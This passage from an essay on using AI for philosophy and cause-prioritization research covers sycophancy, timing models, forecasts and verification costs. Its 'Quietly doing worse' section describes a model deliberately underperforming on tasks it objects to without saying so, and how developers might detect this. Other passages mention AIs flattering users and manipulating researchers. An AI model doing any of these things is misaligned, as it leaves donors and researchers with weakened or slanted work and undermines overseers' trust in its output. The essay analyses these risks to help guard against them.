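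The proposals make this worse. Several ladders that begin with the same human philosophers could all inherit the same blind spot. Bentham's Bulldog also relies on AIs learning human intuitions from what people have written, which would help them start in the right place but also give them a common source of error.

Shulman makes a similar argument about agreement between political opponents. If left-wing and right-wing computer scientists separately trained AIs to predict events accurately, he expects the AIs would agree on the facts, much as scientists of all religions agree about when the dinosaurs lived. The argument is good for questions where events can correct a biased model. But if the same AIs agreed about the moral weight of hens, they might both just be repeating the prevailing view in twenty-first-century English writing. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if developers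 had trained some of the models on writing from other centuries and moral traditions.

### Will it do the philosophy we want?

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith is more worried about whether AI will use philosophical ability in the way we would want than about whether it can become good at philosophy. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the piece in a personal capacity.

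He thinks of philosophy as a way of extending our concepts to unfamiliar cases. We learn words like "honest" and "harm" from ordinary examples and then have to apply them to new situations. Philosophers propose a general principle, compare it with their intuitions about cases, and revise whichever seems weaker until the two are consistent. AI systems will have to do this constantly, because they will face decisions that no human has faced.

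There may be no objectively correct way to do philosophy. Carlsmith gives the example of whether we may use pigs in medical experiments. Different people could extend the same moral concepts to pigs differently without any of them making a mistake. We might still care a great deal that AI extends them as we would. He therefore calls the goal "human-like" philosophy, meaning the kind that humans would endorse on reflection, and leaves open which humans.

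Carlsmith divides the problem into capability, which is whether an AI can do this kind of philosophy well, and disposition, which is whether it actually does it rather than some other kind. He expects sufficiently advanced AI to get the capability by default, because a system that is better than people at everything will also be better at working out what people would conclude. Such an AI could still lack the disposition. For example, it could know exactly how we would extend the concept of honesty and still act on a different concept of its own.

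His optimism about capability depends partly on the "human-like" goal. If ethics is about what people would endorse after reflection, an AI can get better at it by getting better at predicting people, and we can at least check predictions. But if there are moral truths independent of what anyone would endorse, an AI could predict us perfectly and still repeat all our mistakes.

Disposition is harder to train because developers have to recognise the right behaviour in order to reward it. Carlsmith considers this difficult for any research that relies on argument, but gives two reasons why it may be harder in philosophy. First, developers can score an AI's short-term forecasts and hope that the skill extends to longer ones, but ethics never provides such feedback, and even when philosophers agree, they could be wrong. Second, if our way of doing ethics is peculiar to humans, an AI is less likely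 to pick it up from training in other subjects than it is to pick up good scientific reasoning.

Asking people what they want will not always help. Suppose an AI is trying not to manipulate a donor, and it knows she will favour hens if it compares the options in human years and nets if it compares them in hen years. (The earlier calculation with two possible moral weights gave opposite rankings in this way.) Either way, it influences her answer. Carlsmith thinks we understand manipulation poorly, and that very capable AIs would face such choices constantly. Getting them systematically wrong could be catastrophic.

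Carlsmith thinks people can build such systems before settling all of ethics, because most philosophical errors are survivable and it doesn't take subtle philosophy to see that an AI shouldn't kill people or lie about its motives. He would first build AIs that avoid these obvious wrongs, then use them to help with subtler problems. Developers could also train models on good examples of people applying a principle to a difficult new case, and study what happens to a model's values when it reflects on them for a long time. But Carlsmith says the problem of manipulation can't be left for later, since the AIs that help with the research could already be manipulating the researchers.

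### What is good philosophy?

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about these questions for many years, replied that Carlsmith had not emphasised the difficulties enough. Dai traces much of the trouble to our lack of an explicit understanding of what philosophy is or should be. (He also fears that we will discover AI's philosophical weaknesses too late to stop its development.)

Programmers could write checkers for mathematical proofs because logicians had already defined exactly what counts as a proof. Philosophers have no comparable definition of a good argument. They can say when an argument is invalid, but not how much a strong intuition should count against a simple theory, or when to stop looking for objections. Anyone who trains an AI philosopher has to take a position on these questions, if only by choosing the graders.

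Ruthenis agrees. He argues that until somebody works out what philosophical reasoning consists of, nobody can measure whether a philosophical project has succeeded or divide it into tasks to hand over. His theory of ontologies was an attempt to work that out. Bradford Saad, another judge of the competition, liked the theory's ambition but thought it captured at best a fairly narrow aspect of philosophy. According to AI Impacts, reading the entries left Saad even more convinced that big theoretical insights about automating philosophy are extremely difficult to find, but more optimistic about narrower projects such as datasets and tests.

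People do learn philosophy without a definition of it. Students write essays, teachers criticise them, and after some years many students can tell a good objection from a bad one. The success of training on expert ratings suggests that AI can, to some extent, learn the same way. Dai's worry applies most strongly once an AI goes beyond its teachers, because without an account of what the examples it learned from had in common, nobody could tell whether a strange new argument was a breakthrough or a mistake.

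### Telling people what they want to hear

Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate answers they agree with more highly. This encourages sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Sycophancy can earn an AI high ratings when a person grades its philosophy, but it doesn't help when a proof checker grades its mathematics. On the ladder, each generation would also have an incentive to flatter the AI that graded it.

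Chris Leong points out in *An Overview of "Obvious" Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, part of a $4,000 prize-winning entry in 2024, that questions about wisdom are especially likely to reveal the user's own views. A donor who asks whether it is "speciesist" to prefer nets has already revealed which answer she leans towards. She can test whether her wording affects the answer by asking again in the words of someone who finds it absurd to compare hens with children. If the model gives a hen's welfare a weight of 0.3 in one conversation and 0.01 in the other, she has learned that it fits its answers to the user's apparent views, not how much a hen's welfare should count. Shulman's rule about imagining that the political sides were swapped would catch the same fault.

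Leong compares four ways of building a wise adviser. Developers could train it on people's ratings, which is the standard method and the one most exposed to sycophancy. They could work out the principles of wisdom and train it to follow them, though he doubts anyone could complete that work. They could have it choose from a fixed collection of wise sayings, which would be safer but weak. He prefers the fourth approach, which is to train several models, each to imitate a particular person the developers consider wise.

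Developers can check how well a model imitates someone. If it predicts what Hilary Greaves would say about population ethics, they can ask her or compare the prediction with writing they kept out of the training data, whereas finding out whether a piece of advice was wise might take decades. Leong also expects users to trust such advisers less blindly, because they will see the advisers disagree. Linh Chi Nguyen, one of the judges, found his overview useful but was not convinced that imitation was the best approach. Imitation would reproduce Greaves's mistakes along with her insights, and somebody would still have to decide whom to imitate.

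### Quietly doing worse

A model might also do poor work because it has doubts about the task. If it finds a request unethical, it can refuse openly, and then the user knows to look for help elsewhere. But a model that has the capability Carlsmith describes without the disposition could do the job badly and not say so, for example by dropping a promising line of argument.

Cause prioritization raises many questions that a model might find objectionable. If a foundation asked how many hens' suffering would outweigh a child's death, a reluctant model might produce a weak argument for one side, and the foundation might conclude that no better argument existed. In mathematics, a reluctant model could withhold a proof, but a proof checker would reject a false one.

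Developers could test for this in programming by giving a model similar tasks under two descriptions, one that it might object to and one that it wouldn't, and comparing the results. If its true success rates were 40 and 50 percent, they would need nearly 400 independent tasks under each description to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. That is manageable when software grades the answers. In philosophy, experts would have to read almost 800 arguments, and their disagreements would make the difference harder to detect.

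Reading the model's reasoning would help somewhat. Manley says if developers train an AI to be very capable at philosophy, people will probably want to inspect its whole chain of reasoning rather than trust its hunches. Oscar Delaney, a runner-up in the 2024 competition, argued for the same reason against making AIs "wise" if that means people must take their advice on faith. But readers can only inspect the reasoning that a model writes down, and checking it for mistakes won't reveal arguments the model left out.

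A foundation could also ask the model for the best case on each side and have philosophers compare the two without knowing which side the model favors. If the model had held back on one side, that case might look weaker than one the philosophers could write themselves. But if the model objected to comparing hens and children at all, both cases might be equally weak, so comparing them would reveal nothing.

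## Will the tools arrive before the decisions they should inform?

Suppose developers find a way to train AI that does philosophy well. A donor will benefit only if she has its answer, and has reason to believe it, before she must commit her money. Let T be the time until the tool exists, L the lag while people learn to use it and persuade whoever decides, and D the time until the decision. The tool helps only if

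T + L ≤ D

Imagine that a foundation's board will divide its budget between hen welfare and bed nets in 24 months, and that a system able to do the analysis is built in 18. The staff spend two months using it and checking its work, and the board takes another three to accept a conclusion it dislikes. That leaves one month before the decision. If the company that built the system keeps it from outsiders for the first three months, the board accepts the conclusion two months too late.

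In February 2026, Vaintrob and her co-authors guessed that capacity for strategic research would grow a hundredfold in about five years, with a range of perhaps 1.5 to 15 years. Because the range is so wide, the chance that the tools will help in time depends heavily on when the decision is due.

### An illustration

A lognormal curve is a convenient way to turn such a guess into probabilities. It assumes that the logarithm of the arrival time follows a bell curve, so arriving in half the median time or less is as likely as taking twice the median or more. A median of 5 years and a spread (sigma) of 0.9 put about 80 percent of the probability between 1.5 and 15 years, which fits the guess reasonably well. The choice of curve is only illustrative, and Vaintrob and her co-authors did not use one. With median M, the chance of help in time is

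Φ( ln((D − L)/M) / 0.9 )

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. For a decision due in 2 years and a lag of half a year, (2 − 0.5)/5 is 0.3. Its logarithm is −1.20, and dividing by 0.9 gives −1.34. About 9 percent of a bell curve lies below that point. The table repeats the calculation for other deadlines, for a longer lag and for an earlier median.

| Decision due in | Median 5 years, lag 6 months | Median 5 years, lag 2 years | Median 2 years, lag 6 months |
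|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.09 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 5 years | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| 10 years | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 20 years | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Each entry is a value for p, the chance in Ord's discount formula that help arrives in time. With a 5-year median, p exceeds 90 percent only for the decision 20 years away, which supports his doubt that many questions reach that level.

The last column holds the deadlines fixed, but faster AI progress would bring many decisions forward too. Suppose the tool's median arrival falls from 5 years to 2, and a decision due in 10 years moves up in proportion, to 4. The chance of help in time then falls from 0.76 to 0.73 with a six-month lag, and from 0.70 to 0.50 with a two-year lag. Boards and parliaments do not meet more often just because AI is improving faster, so a fast transition could leave people with less good advice than a slow one, even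 though the tools arrive earlier.

### The forecasts of November 2026

Since Vaintrob and her co-authors made their guess, several forecasters have come to expect much faster progress. The main reason is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

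The estimate is fragile. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

Five days later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised its predictions. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all say that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. Roughly, an AI company would rather keep such an AI and fire all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before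 2028.

In August, the same group had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that its forecasts had hardly changed. At that time, even the most aggressive version of their model put the chance of the acceleration they now infer from METR's report at less than 4 percent. Estimates that move this far in three months could move again, in either direction. Their simpler methods still give dates for the superhuman researcher ranging from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

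Others accept the direction of the change but not its full size. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz warns equally against plans that need more time than 2027 allows and plans that fail if nothing dramatic happens that year.

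OpenAI's own target is a little later. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has already built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found company leaders only slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. If the same ratio held for longer predictions, which nobody has tested, OpenAI's researcher would arrive between March 2028 and early 2031.

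### What these forecasts imply for philosophy

A superhuman AI researcher need not be good at philosophy, because its job is to improve AI systems and it can usually test its ideas by experiment. The second milestone covers "virtually all tasks", which should include philosophy. But the evidence for it comes almost entirely from AI research, so the 35 to 65 percent estimate depends on the assumption that automated AI research would quickly produce AI that is good at everything else.

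Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, challenges this assumption. People who expect slow progress often grant that AI will automate AI research. They doubt that the result will spread to other fields, because developers must still collect data from those fields, and METR's report has no evidence on that point. Cause prioritization involves many tasks with fuzzy goals. Tadepalli finds it plausible that such tasks will slow progress, though he says he hasn't thought about it enough to argue the case.

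He also doubts that AI helps AI researchers as much as they report. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep its best model instead of an older one, and the median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power or 40 percent of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that this implies they work about 1.3 times as fast. The two questions differ, since OpenAI's compares new AI with older AI, but the gap is a good reason not to base a forecast on self-reports.

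Tadepalli's own experience is closer to cause prioritization than any of these figures. With AI, he wrote an analysis of METR's report in eight hours, about a fifth of the full working week he thinks it would otherwise have taken. The analysis largely endorsed METR's findings, but by 22 November, with new evidence and time to reflect, he had grown uncomfortable with that endorsement. He does not blame the AI, and one case proves little. But a donor would care how long he took to reach a conclusion he was willing to stand by, and AI had shortened only part of that time.

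The steady rise in conceptual reasoning scores is less dramatic than the change the forecasts describe. An AI that judges objections as well as Emery Cooper does would be very useful, but it would not by itself multiply a field's research a hundredfold.

The jump from useful to hundredfold could nonetheless be sudden. As MacAskill's *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* points out, once AI can fill a role, an organisation can hire as much of it as it can pay for, without a recruitment round or a drop in quality as it expands. A field with a few dozen researchers might wait years for the first AI that can replace one of them, then have the equivalent of thousands within a month. Someone who takes the November forecasts seriously but expects philosophy to lag a little might reasonably use the 2-year median in the table. Someone persuaded by Tadepalli could still sensibly guess 5 years.

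### If engineering speeds up first

The order in which AI gains its abilities may matter more than when it gains any one of them. Cooper and colleagues argue that whether people deal with AI's risks in time depends largely on how early AI can do risk-reducing work, relative to when it gains dangerous abilities. The default order is unfavourable because AI learns fastest where software can check its answers.

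Suppose AI makes engineering four times as fast from the start of 2028 and becomes equally useful for conceptual work at the start of 2030. In those two years, engineers get through eight years of change at the old pace, and the people who think about what to do with the results get two years of thinking done. If conceptual help had come first, the same people would have entered 2028 with several extra years of analysis behind them. (The numbers are invented.)

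The harm from the unfavourable order would depend on the length of the gap. Mowshowitz expects a superhuman AI researcher to lead quickly to AI that is better than people at everything, which might leave a gap of only a few months. If Tadepalli's bottleneck is real, the gap could last for years. A short gap is not obviously safer, because a lot could happen during it and nobody would have time to use the better advice when it came. A long gap would give human researchers more time, but engineering would already have changed the world they were working on.

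OpenAI's account of its own research fits this order. Its agents write code and run experiments, while people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. More recently, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported that the agents complete 46 percent of the research tasks delegated to them that would take a person two to four hours. Even at OpenAI, which has gone furthest to measure this automation, people still do the part of research that most resembles cause prioritization.

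AI may automate strategic research in stages. Vaintrob and her co-authors suggest that AI might work well within an existing set of concepts before it can devise good new ones. An AI could then produce a thousand competent papers on how to prevent an AI takeover that all share a mistaken idea of what a takeover would look like. On this view, people who clarify concepts now would make a lot of later AI work more valuable. One reader was sceptical, because such work is among the slowest to do and the hardest to evaluate. It is also worthwhile only if AI remains weak at devising concepts for a while after it gains the other abilities.

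### Which decisions come early?

Few whole subjects can be filed as early or late. Vaintrob and her co-authors split several areas of AI strategy into questions that could affect decisions soon and questions they would leave for later:

| Area | Work on now | Leave for later |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Rules for managing weaker AI systems, including steps towards later rules | A legal system for living alongside superintelligent agents |
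| AI safety | Dangers from AI systems that are not yet superintelligent | How governments could align or deploy superintelligence |
| Seizures of power | Near-term coups and the concentration of power | Coups that only very strong AI would make possible |
| Space | When the issue will arise, and whether to build support for some principles | How to divide up galaxies and enforce the division |
| Deals with AI systems | Whether AI systems able to make deals will exist before people want to make them | What goals a misaligned AI would need for it to prefer a deal to sabotage |
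| AI welfare | Which trends will be hard to reverse, and precautions against bad outcomes | How companies should respond to different kinds of self-report from AI systems |

Rules for frontier AI, the most capable systems, belong firmly in the early group. Lifland and colleagues want the industry to pause or substantially slow development of these systems, with an international agreement to follow. If they are right about 2027, governments have about a year. The chance of hundredfold help within a year is under 1 percent on the illustrative curve with a 5-year median and 6 percent on the one with a 2-year median. The decision also involves conceptual work that people will have to do with the tools they have. Lorica notes that regulators would have to define AI-driven self-improvement. A company whose engineers use AI to write most of their code might meet one definition but not another, and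 a bad definition could miss the dangerous cases or cover the whole industry.

Companies also have to decide early how AI systems should behave, because they choose a character for each model they release and can't wait until philosophers have better tools. Vaintrob and her co-authors list near-term AI behaviour among the questions to work on now, and MacAskill includes AI character among the areas he wants more altruists to enter. A company can easily revise its choice in the next model, but it may be harder to change what hundreds of millions of users have come to expect, or what later models have learned from the current one if companies use it to help train them.

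Some donations can wait for better research, and others can't. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill expects hundreds of people whose wealth depends on AI companies to have very substantial sums to give away, with new donations in the billions of dollars. Unlike a legislator facing a crisis, a donor can put off her decision. Her shares may rise a great deal if AI transforms the economy (MacAskill suggests tenfold or more), and research on where to give will improve. But a grant intended to influence how the transition goes is useless once the transition is over. She might therefore decide quickly about grants of that kind and wait to choose between helping hens and buying bed nets, although some children and hens would go without help in the meantime.

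Nobody will divide up galaxies soon, but work on a distant decision can require an early start. Vaintrob and her co-authors make an exception for the question of how beings of vastly different sizes and intelligence could live together well. The answer may not matter until well after advanced AI arrives, but they think finding it could require new theory and many steps that must be done in order. In the inequality above, L is then large even with a good tool. The exception is reasonable if AI can't speed up those steps, but it would be easy to abuse because most philosophers could make the same argument for their own subject.

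### The dispute over AI welfare

The sharpest disagreement was over where to place AI welfare. The commenter who worried about bad norms wanted people to study cheap ways of improving AI welfare now, and to try to set good norms while that is easy. They also thought it useful to study the subject before the public takes an interest, since people may soon start to care about it for misleading reasons, and early research could make the discussion saner.

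The objection became stronger in October 2026, when Anthropic changed its usage policy to ban "abusive or cruel behavior" towards Claude (AI Forecast Ledger, *The Wire*, 2026). The company made a decision about AI welfare without waiting for a theory of digital minds, and other companies now have to decide whether to copy it.

A usage policy is easy to repeal, so the ban alone locks nothing in. The stronger reason to doubt the placing is that it holds only if AI systems with moral standing are not about to appear in large numbers. Few people had good reason to be confident of that in February, and the November forecasts make such confidence harder to justify, because they give a substantial chance of AI workers that match top experts before 2028. Intelligence does not imply the ability to suffer, but companies would run enormous numbers of these systems. If there is a 10 percent chance that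 they can suffer, it would be better to study cheap precautions before the first billion copies are running than after.

### Who gets the tools, and who uses them

T in the inequality is the date when a tool becomes available to the people who need it, which can be much later than the date when it first exists. METR's staff had 11 weeks of unusual access to Anthropic, but according to Lorica even they did not have unrestricted access to its internal systems or unreleased models. A philosopher at a small charity will have much less access. If a company spends the first months using its strongest systems internally to improve AI, the people who most need strategic advice about that process will be working with older systems.

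The delay is short for some tools. Alexander judges that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems that match top human forecasters. A donor who wants a forecast can buy the best system now or wait half a year for something similar in a product she already has. That wait matters little for a decision about space, but it takes up all the time available before a law due next spring.

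Researchers who have a tool also may not use it for the hard parts of their work. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's requests. Scientists often asked the AI to propose a research direction, but when they had a specific question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. They followed up on about a third of requests, and more often when the task needed more expertise. Two of the study's three authors work at OpenAI, and the third is affiliated with it. All the scientists had chosen to enrol, and none of the seven fields was philosophy, so adoption among philosophers may well be slower.

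Checking can take up much of the time that AI saves. AI Forecast Ledger summarises a study in which AI agents led programmers to write more code without shipping more software, because people could not review it any faster. The same could happen with research reports. Suppose a report takes ten days to draft and five days for an expert to check. If AI cuts the drafting to one day, the total falls from 15 days to 6, so the team produces 2.5 times as many reports. If drafting becomes instant, the team still produces only three times as many. To produce a hundred times as many, the team could spend little more than an hour on each report. Vaintrob and her co-authors' hundredfold threshold therefore requires AI that people trust to check arguments as well as write them, and AI judges are still too generous to be trusted with the checking.

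Somebody then has to act on the answer. MacAskill strongly expects that, by default, people won't change their strategic picture or their activities fast enough as AI produces new arguments. Vaintrob and her co-authors also warn against assuming that everyone will quickly defer to AI advice. People shouldn't defer quickly, because bad arguments can be persuasive.

Some tools may be worse at persuading people than the slow methods they replace. Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness* describes possible tools that would produce scenario plans on demand and analyze public information to give everyone professional-grade political intelligence. A reader with experience of scenario planning objected that the main value of the exercise often comes from getting the relevant people into a room to think about the future together, and wondered how often anyone reads the resulting document.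 If a minister receives a perfect set of scenarios in ten minutes, her colleagues miss the three days of workshops in which they would have got used to the idea that the plan might fail. Planners could still hold the workshop and use AI to prepare it, but that would improve the discussion more than it would shorten the delay.

### Bringing useful tools forward

People can change the order in which AI abilities arrive. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* proposes speeding up the applications that would help people handle the largest risks. Cooper and colleagues similarly suggest selectively improving the skills models need to reason about governing AI, aligning it and avoiding catastrophic failures of cooperation between AI systems. They built their benchmarks partly because developers can't easily improve an ability they have no way to measure.

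On the illustrative curve with a 5-year median and a six-month lag, bringing the tools forward by a year has these effects:

| Decision due in | Chance of help in time | Chance if the tools come a year sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| 5 years | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| 10 years | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Getting help from the tools sooner matters most for decisions a few years away, since a decision due in ten years will probably have that help anyway. If the lag between the tools' arrival and their use is at least a year, shortening it by a year would do as much good as having the tools arrive a year earlier, and it may be cheaper. A foundation could shorten the lag by agreeing in advance what evidence would change its mind, giving its staff practice with today's models, and finding reviewers before it needs them.

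Having people do some of the research could also help. One reader of the just-in-time argument compared automating research to hiring, which is easier when you know how to do the work well yourself. If a philosopher spends a month on the moral weight of hens, AI may be able to redo all of her work in 2030, but she leaves a worked example, a list of tempting mistakes and a clearer idea of what a good answer would contain. The same reader asked whether a group like Forethought should spend most of its time making sure the handover goes well, given how much of the plan is to hand strategy over to later AI. Research done by people helps less with that handover as examples accumulate, since a developer learns less from the tenth human-written analysis of a question than from the first.

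Selectively improving some of an AI's abilities risks improving others too. "Research taste", a researcher's judgement about which experiments are worth running, is central to the AI Futures Project's models. Training that improves an AI's judgement about arguments could also improve its research taste, and so speed up the progress that people wanted time to think about. Tools that help people coordinate could also help bad actors collude, as Vaintrob and her co-authors point out. Such proposals are safest when the tool has a narrow purpose, such as checking cost-effectiveness models or mapping the arguments about animal welfare, and riskiest when they involve making a frontier model wiser in general and hoping that its owner uses the wisdom for strategy first.

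Slowing AI development would delay the tools, but it could improve the odds of using them in time. In the earlier example with a two-year lag, the chance of timely help was 0.50 when both the tool and the decision came quickly, and 0.70 when both took two and a half times as long to arrive. The extra time helps because people still need only two years to absorb the advice. A slowdown that applied only to engineering would help more, though nobody has shown how to slow one kind of AI progress without slowing the other.

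## Which research would become cheap, and what would still need people now?

AI will make some prioritization research cheap long before the rest. For example, in the seasonal malaria programmes that GiveWell funds, a health worker oversees a child's first dose, but carers give the second and third at home. The programme's value depends heavily on whether they do. When GiveWell asked AI to criticise its analysis, the AI suggested testing dried blood spots instead of relying on what carers remember. An AI can make that suggestion in minutes and recalculate the programme's value for any result, but people still have to visit the villages and collect the blood.

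Four questions help to predict how far AI will cut the cost of a piece of research:

1. Can people check the output cheaply? Software can rerun a spreadsheet, but an expert may need days to judge a new argument.
2. Is the material in text or data that AI can read? The editor's introduction to Himmelreich and Meyer's article mentions a tool for summarising science that seemed to have access to little philosophy, and so was no use for philosophical questions.
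3. Does the work need elapsed time or access to people? GiveWell wants to know whether malnutrition programmes draw health workers away from other care. It hopes to find out partly from surveys before and after a programme enters an area.
4. Does the answer turn on values?

The table ranks nine kinds of research, starting with those where AI should save the most. Nobody has measured these savings across the field, so the last column is a judgement.

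| Kind of research | Cheap to check? | In text or data? | Needs time or people? | Turns on values? | Likely saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis of an existing model | Yes | Yes | No | No | Very large |
| Updating a literature review | Mostly | Mostly | No | No | Very large |
| Working out what a moral theory implies | Often | Yes | No | Not once someone has chosen the theory | Large |
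| Forecasts for the next few months | Yes, after a wait | Mostly | No | No | Large |
| First cost-effectiveness model of a new cause | Partly | Partly | Sometimes | Partly | Moderate |
| Criticism of a finished report | Partly | Partly | No | A little | Moderate |
| Interviews and field studies | Mostly | No | Yes | No | Small |
| New concepts | No | Mostly | No | Sometimes | Small now, perhaps very large later |
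| Moral weights | No | Partly | Sometimes | Yes | Small |

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, similarly sorts work by how new it is and how easily people can check it. Frontier research and strategy score badly on both, because people have to tell the AI what they want and judge what it produces. Liang treats the time needed for trials, interviews and other real-world work as a separate limit that better reasoning can't remove.

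Devising new concepts is the hardest kind of research to place in this order. Bentham's Bulldog points out that philosophy mostly needs no experiments, so it could move quickly once AI is good at it. The cost of devising concepts could therefore fall very suddenly, while the cost of field studies could not. Moral weights come last because AI can calculate how much weight a hen's welfare needs for helping hens to do more good than buying bed nets, but the donor still has to decide whether she gives it more or less weight than that.

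### A 100-hour project

Suppose a foundation spends 100 hours (an invented figure) deciding whether to fund work on farmed fish welfare, and AI makes the reading, modelling and drafting 20 times faster.

| Task | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the literature | 35 | 1.75 |
| Building and testing a model | 25 | 1.25 |
| Drafting | 15 | 0.75 |
| Interviewing farmers and officials | 15 | 15 |
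| Choosing values and making the decision | 10 | 10 |
| Checking the AI's work | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 38.75 |

If nobody checked the AI's work, the project would take 28.75 hours, a 3.5-fold saving. Ten hours of checking would reduce the saving to 2.6-fold, and checking may take longer than that. Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, cites a survey of scientists who save time with AI, in which 46 percent spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking the AI's output. A quarter of the 71.25 hours saved here is about 18 hours, which would reduce the saving to 2.1-fold.

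Faster AI would hardly help from this point. If reading, modelling and drafting became 200 times faster instead of 20, the foundation would save another 3.4 hours. Cutting the number of interviews by a quarter would save more. Liang's model has the same structure as Amdahl's law, which describes how little a computer gains from extra processors when part of a calculation has to run in sequence.

In that model, people divide up the task, tell the AI what they want, check the results and correct mistakes. Better AI reduces the human hours these steps take per unit of work, but a project twice as large still needs about twice as many hours, unless AI can do the whole project alone. Liang acknowledges that this mostly follows from the model's assumptions, and that an AI that kept learning during a project could break the pattern.

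A foundation can also avoid some of the human work because, as Liang notes, one high-level decision can settle many smaller ones. Once it has chosen its moral weights, for example, it can reuse them in its next fifty projects. People could also check the AI's work much less often as it becomes more reliable. If an AI gets each step right 99 percent of the time, a person has to check every 22 steps to keep the chance of an error-free stretch above 80 percent. At 99.9 percent, a check every 223 steps is enough. Liang stresses that each improvement in reliability takes about as much engineering as the last, but a tenfold cut in checking seems worth that effort. The checker must still be able to recognise a wrong step, which is much easier in a spreadsheet than in an argument about the minds of fish.

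The interviews are harder to speed up, and they can delay the project for far longer than the 15 hours of work they involve. If farmers and officials need two months to find time for them, the project will take at least two months, however quickly the AI finishes its part.

### More research, and more to filter

A foundation that can produce reports at less than half the cost will probably produce more of them, including reports on causes that nobody has examined. This could be the greatest benefit of cheap research, but it also makes the results harder to interpret.

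Suppose the true values of causes and the random errors in quick estimates both follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, each with a standard deviation of a factor of two. The foundation picks whichever cause looks best. The table shows the typical result as a multiple of the value of a middling cause.

| Causes examined | How good the top cause looks | How good it really is |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
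| 200 | 15 | 3.8 |

Examining 200 causes instead of 10 nearly doubles the true value of the foundation's choice. But the estimate for that choice is almost four times its true value, up from about twice, because the top cause on a long list usually ranks first partly because its value was overestimated. If the foundation compared this estimate with its well-tested figure for bed nets, it could easily move money to something worse. In this example, if a cause looks 15 times as good as a middling one, the foundation should treat it as about four times as good.

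Researchers can also end up doing less important work because AI makes it easy. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. METR suspects that people take on tasks because AI has made them easy, such as building an interactive dashboard that isn't important to the project. In cause prioritization, a researcher might run yet another sensitivity analysis instead of phoning the officials who run the programme. Even the lower figures may be too high, since METR found in early 2025 that people greatly overestimated how much time AI saved them.

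Academic publishing gives some idea of what happens when research takes less work to produce. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that scientists who adopted language models posted 24 to 89 percent more papers, depending on their field and background. More complex prose went with a higher chance of publication in papers written without AI, but with a lower chance in AI-assisted papers. The data end in June 2024, so they describe much weaker models than today's, but polished writing is unlikely to have become a better sign of careful research since then.

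Some of the extra papers add very little. According to *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026), the number of papers linking a single factor to a health outcome in one American database increased about 47-fold around the time language models became widely available. Hundreds of them tested the same pairs of factor and outcome. Anyone with a public dataset on poverty or animal farming could produce similarly repetitive papers for cause prioritization.

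Reviewers have not kept up with the growth in submissions. Achim reports that submissions to the publisher Elsevier grew by about 20 percent in 2025, to more than 4.2 million, and that in one large submission system the share of review invitations accepted fell from 43 percent in 2018 to 22 percent in 2024. Invitations more than doubled over roughly the same period, so reviewers may be doing about as much work as before, spread over many more papers. The acceptance rate for invitations began falling well before ChatGPT was released.

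*AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle 2026) models how readers decide whether to ignore, check or trust a report when they can't check everything. Suppose a foundation gains $1 million by acting on a correct report and loses $2 million by acting on a wrong one. If a check costs $100,000 of staff time, the foundation should check every report that has between a 10 and a 95 percent chance of being right. If so many reports arrive that checking one takes $600,000 worth of attention from the others, it should only check those with between a 60 and a 70 percent chance. It will then ignore reports by unknown researchers and trust those by famous ones without checking. This would be especially harmful when an unknown researcher has found a cause that everyone else missed.

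The foundation could instead ask an AI to summarise all the reports and tell it what most of them conclude. Kuhle shows when this fails. Suppose careful papers on a yes-or-no question are each right 80 percent of the time, independently of one another, while a share *s* of the literature repeats one AI's answer. When that answer is wrong, most papers are still right only if

0.8 × (1 − *s*) > 0.5

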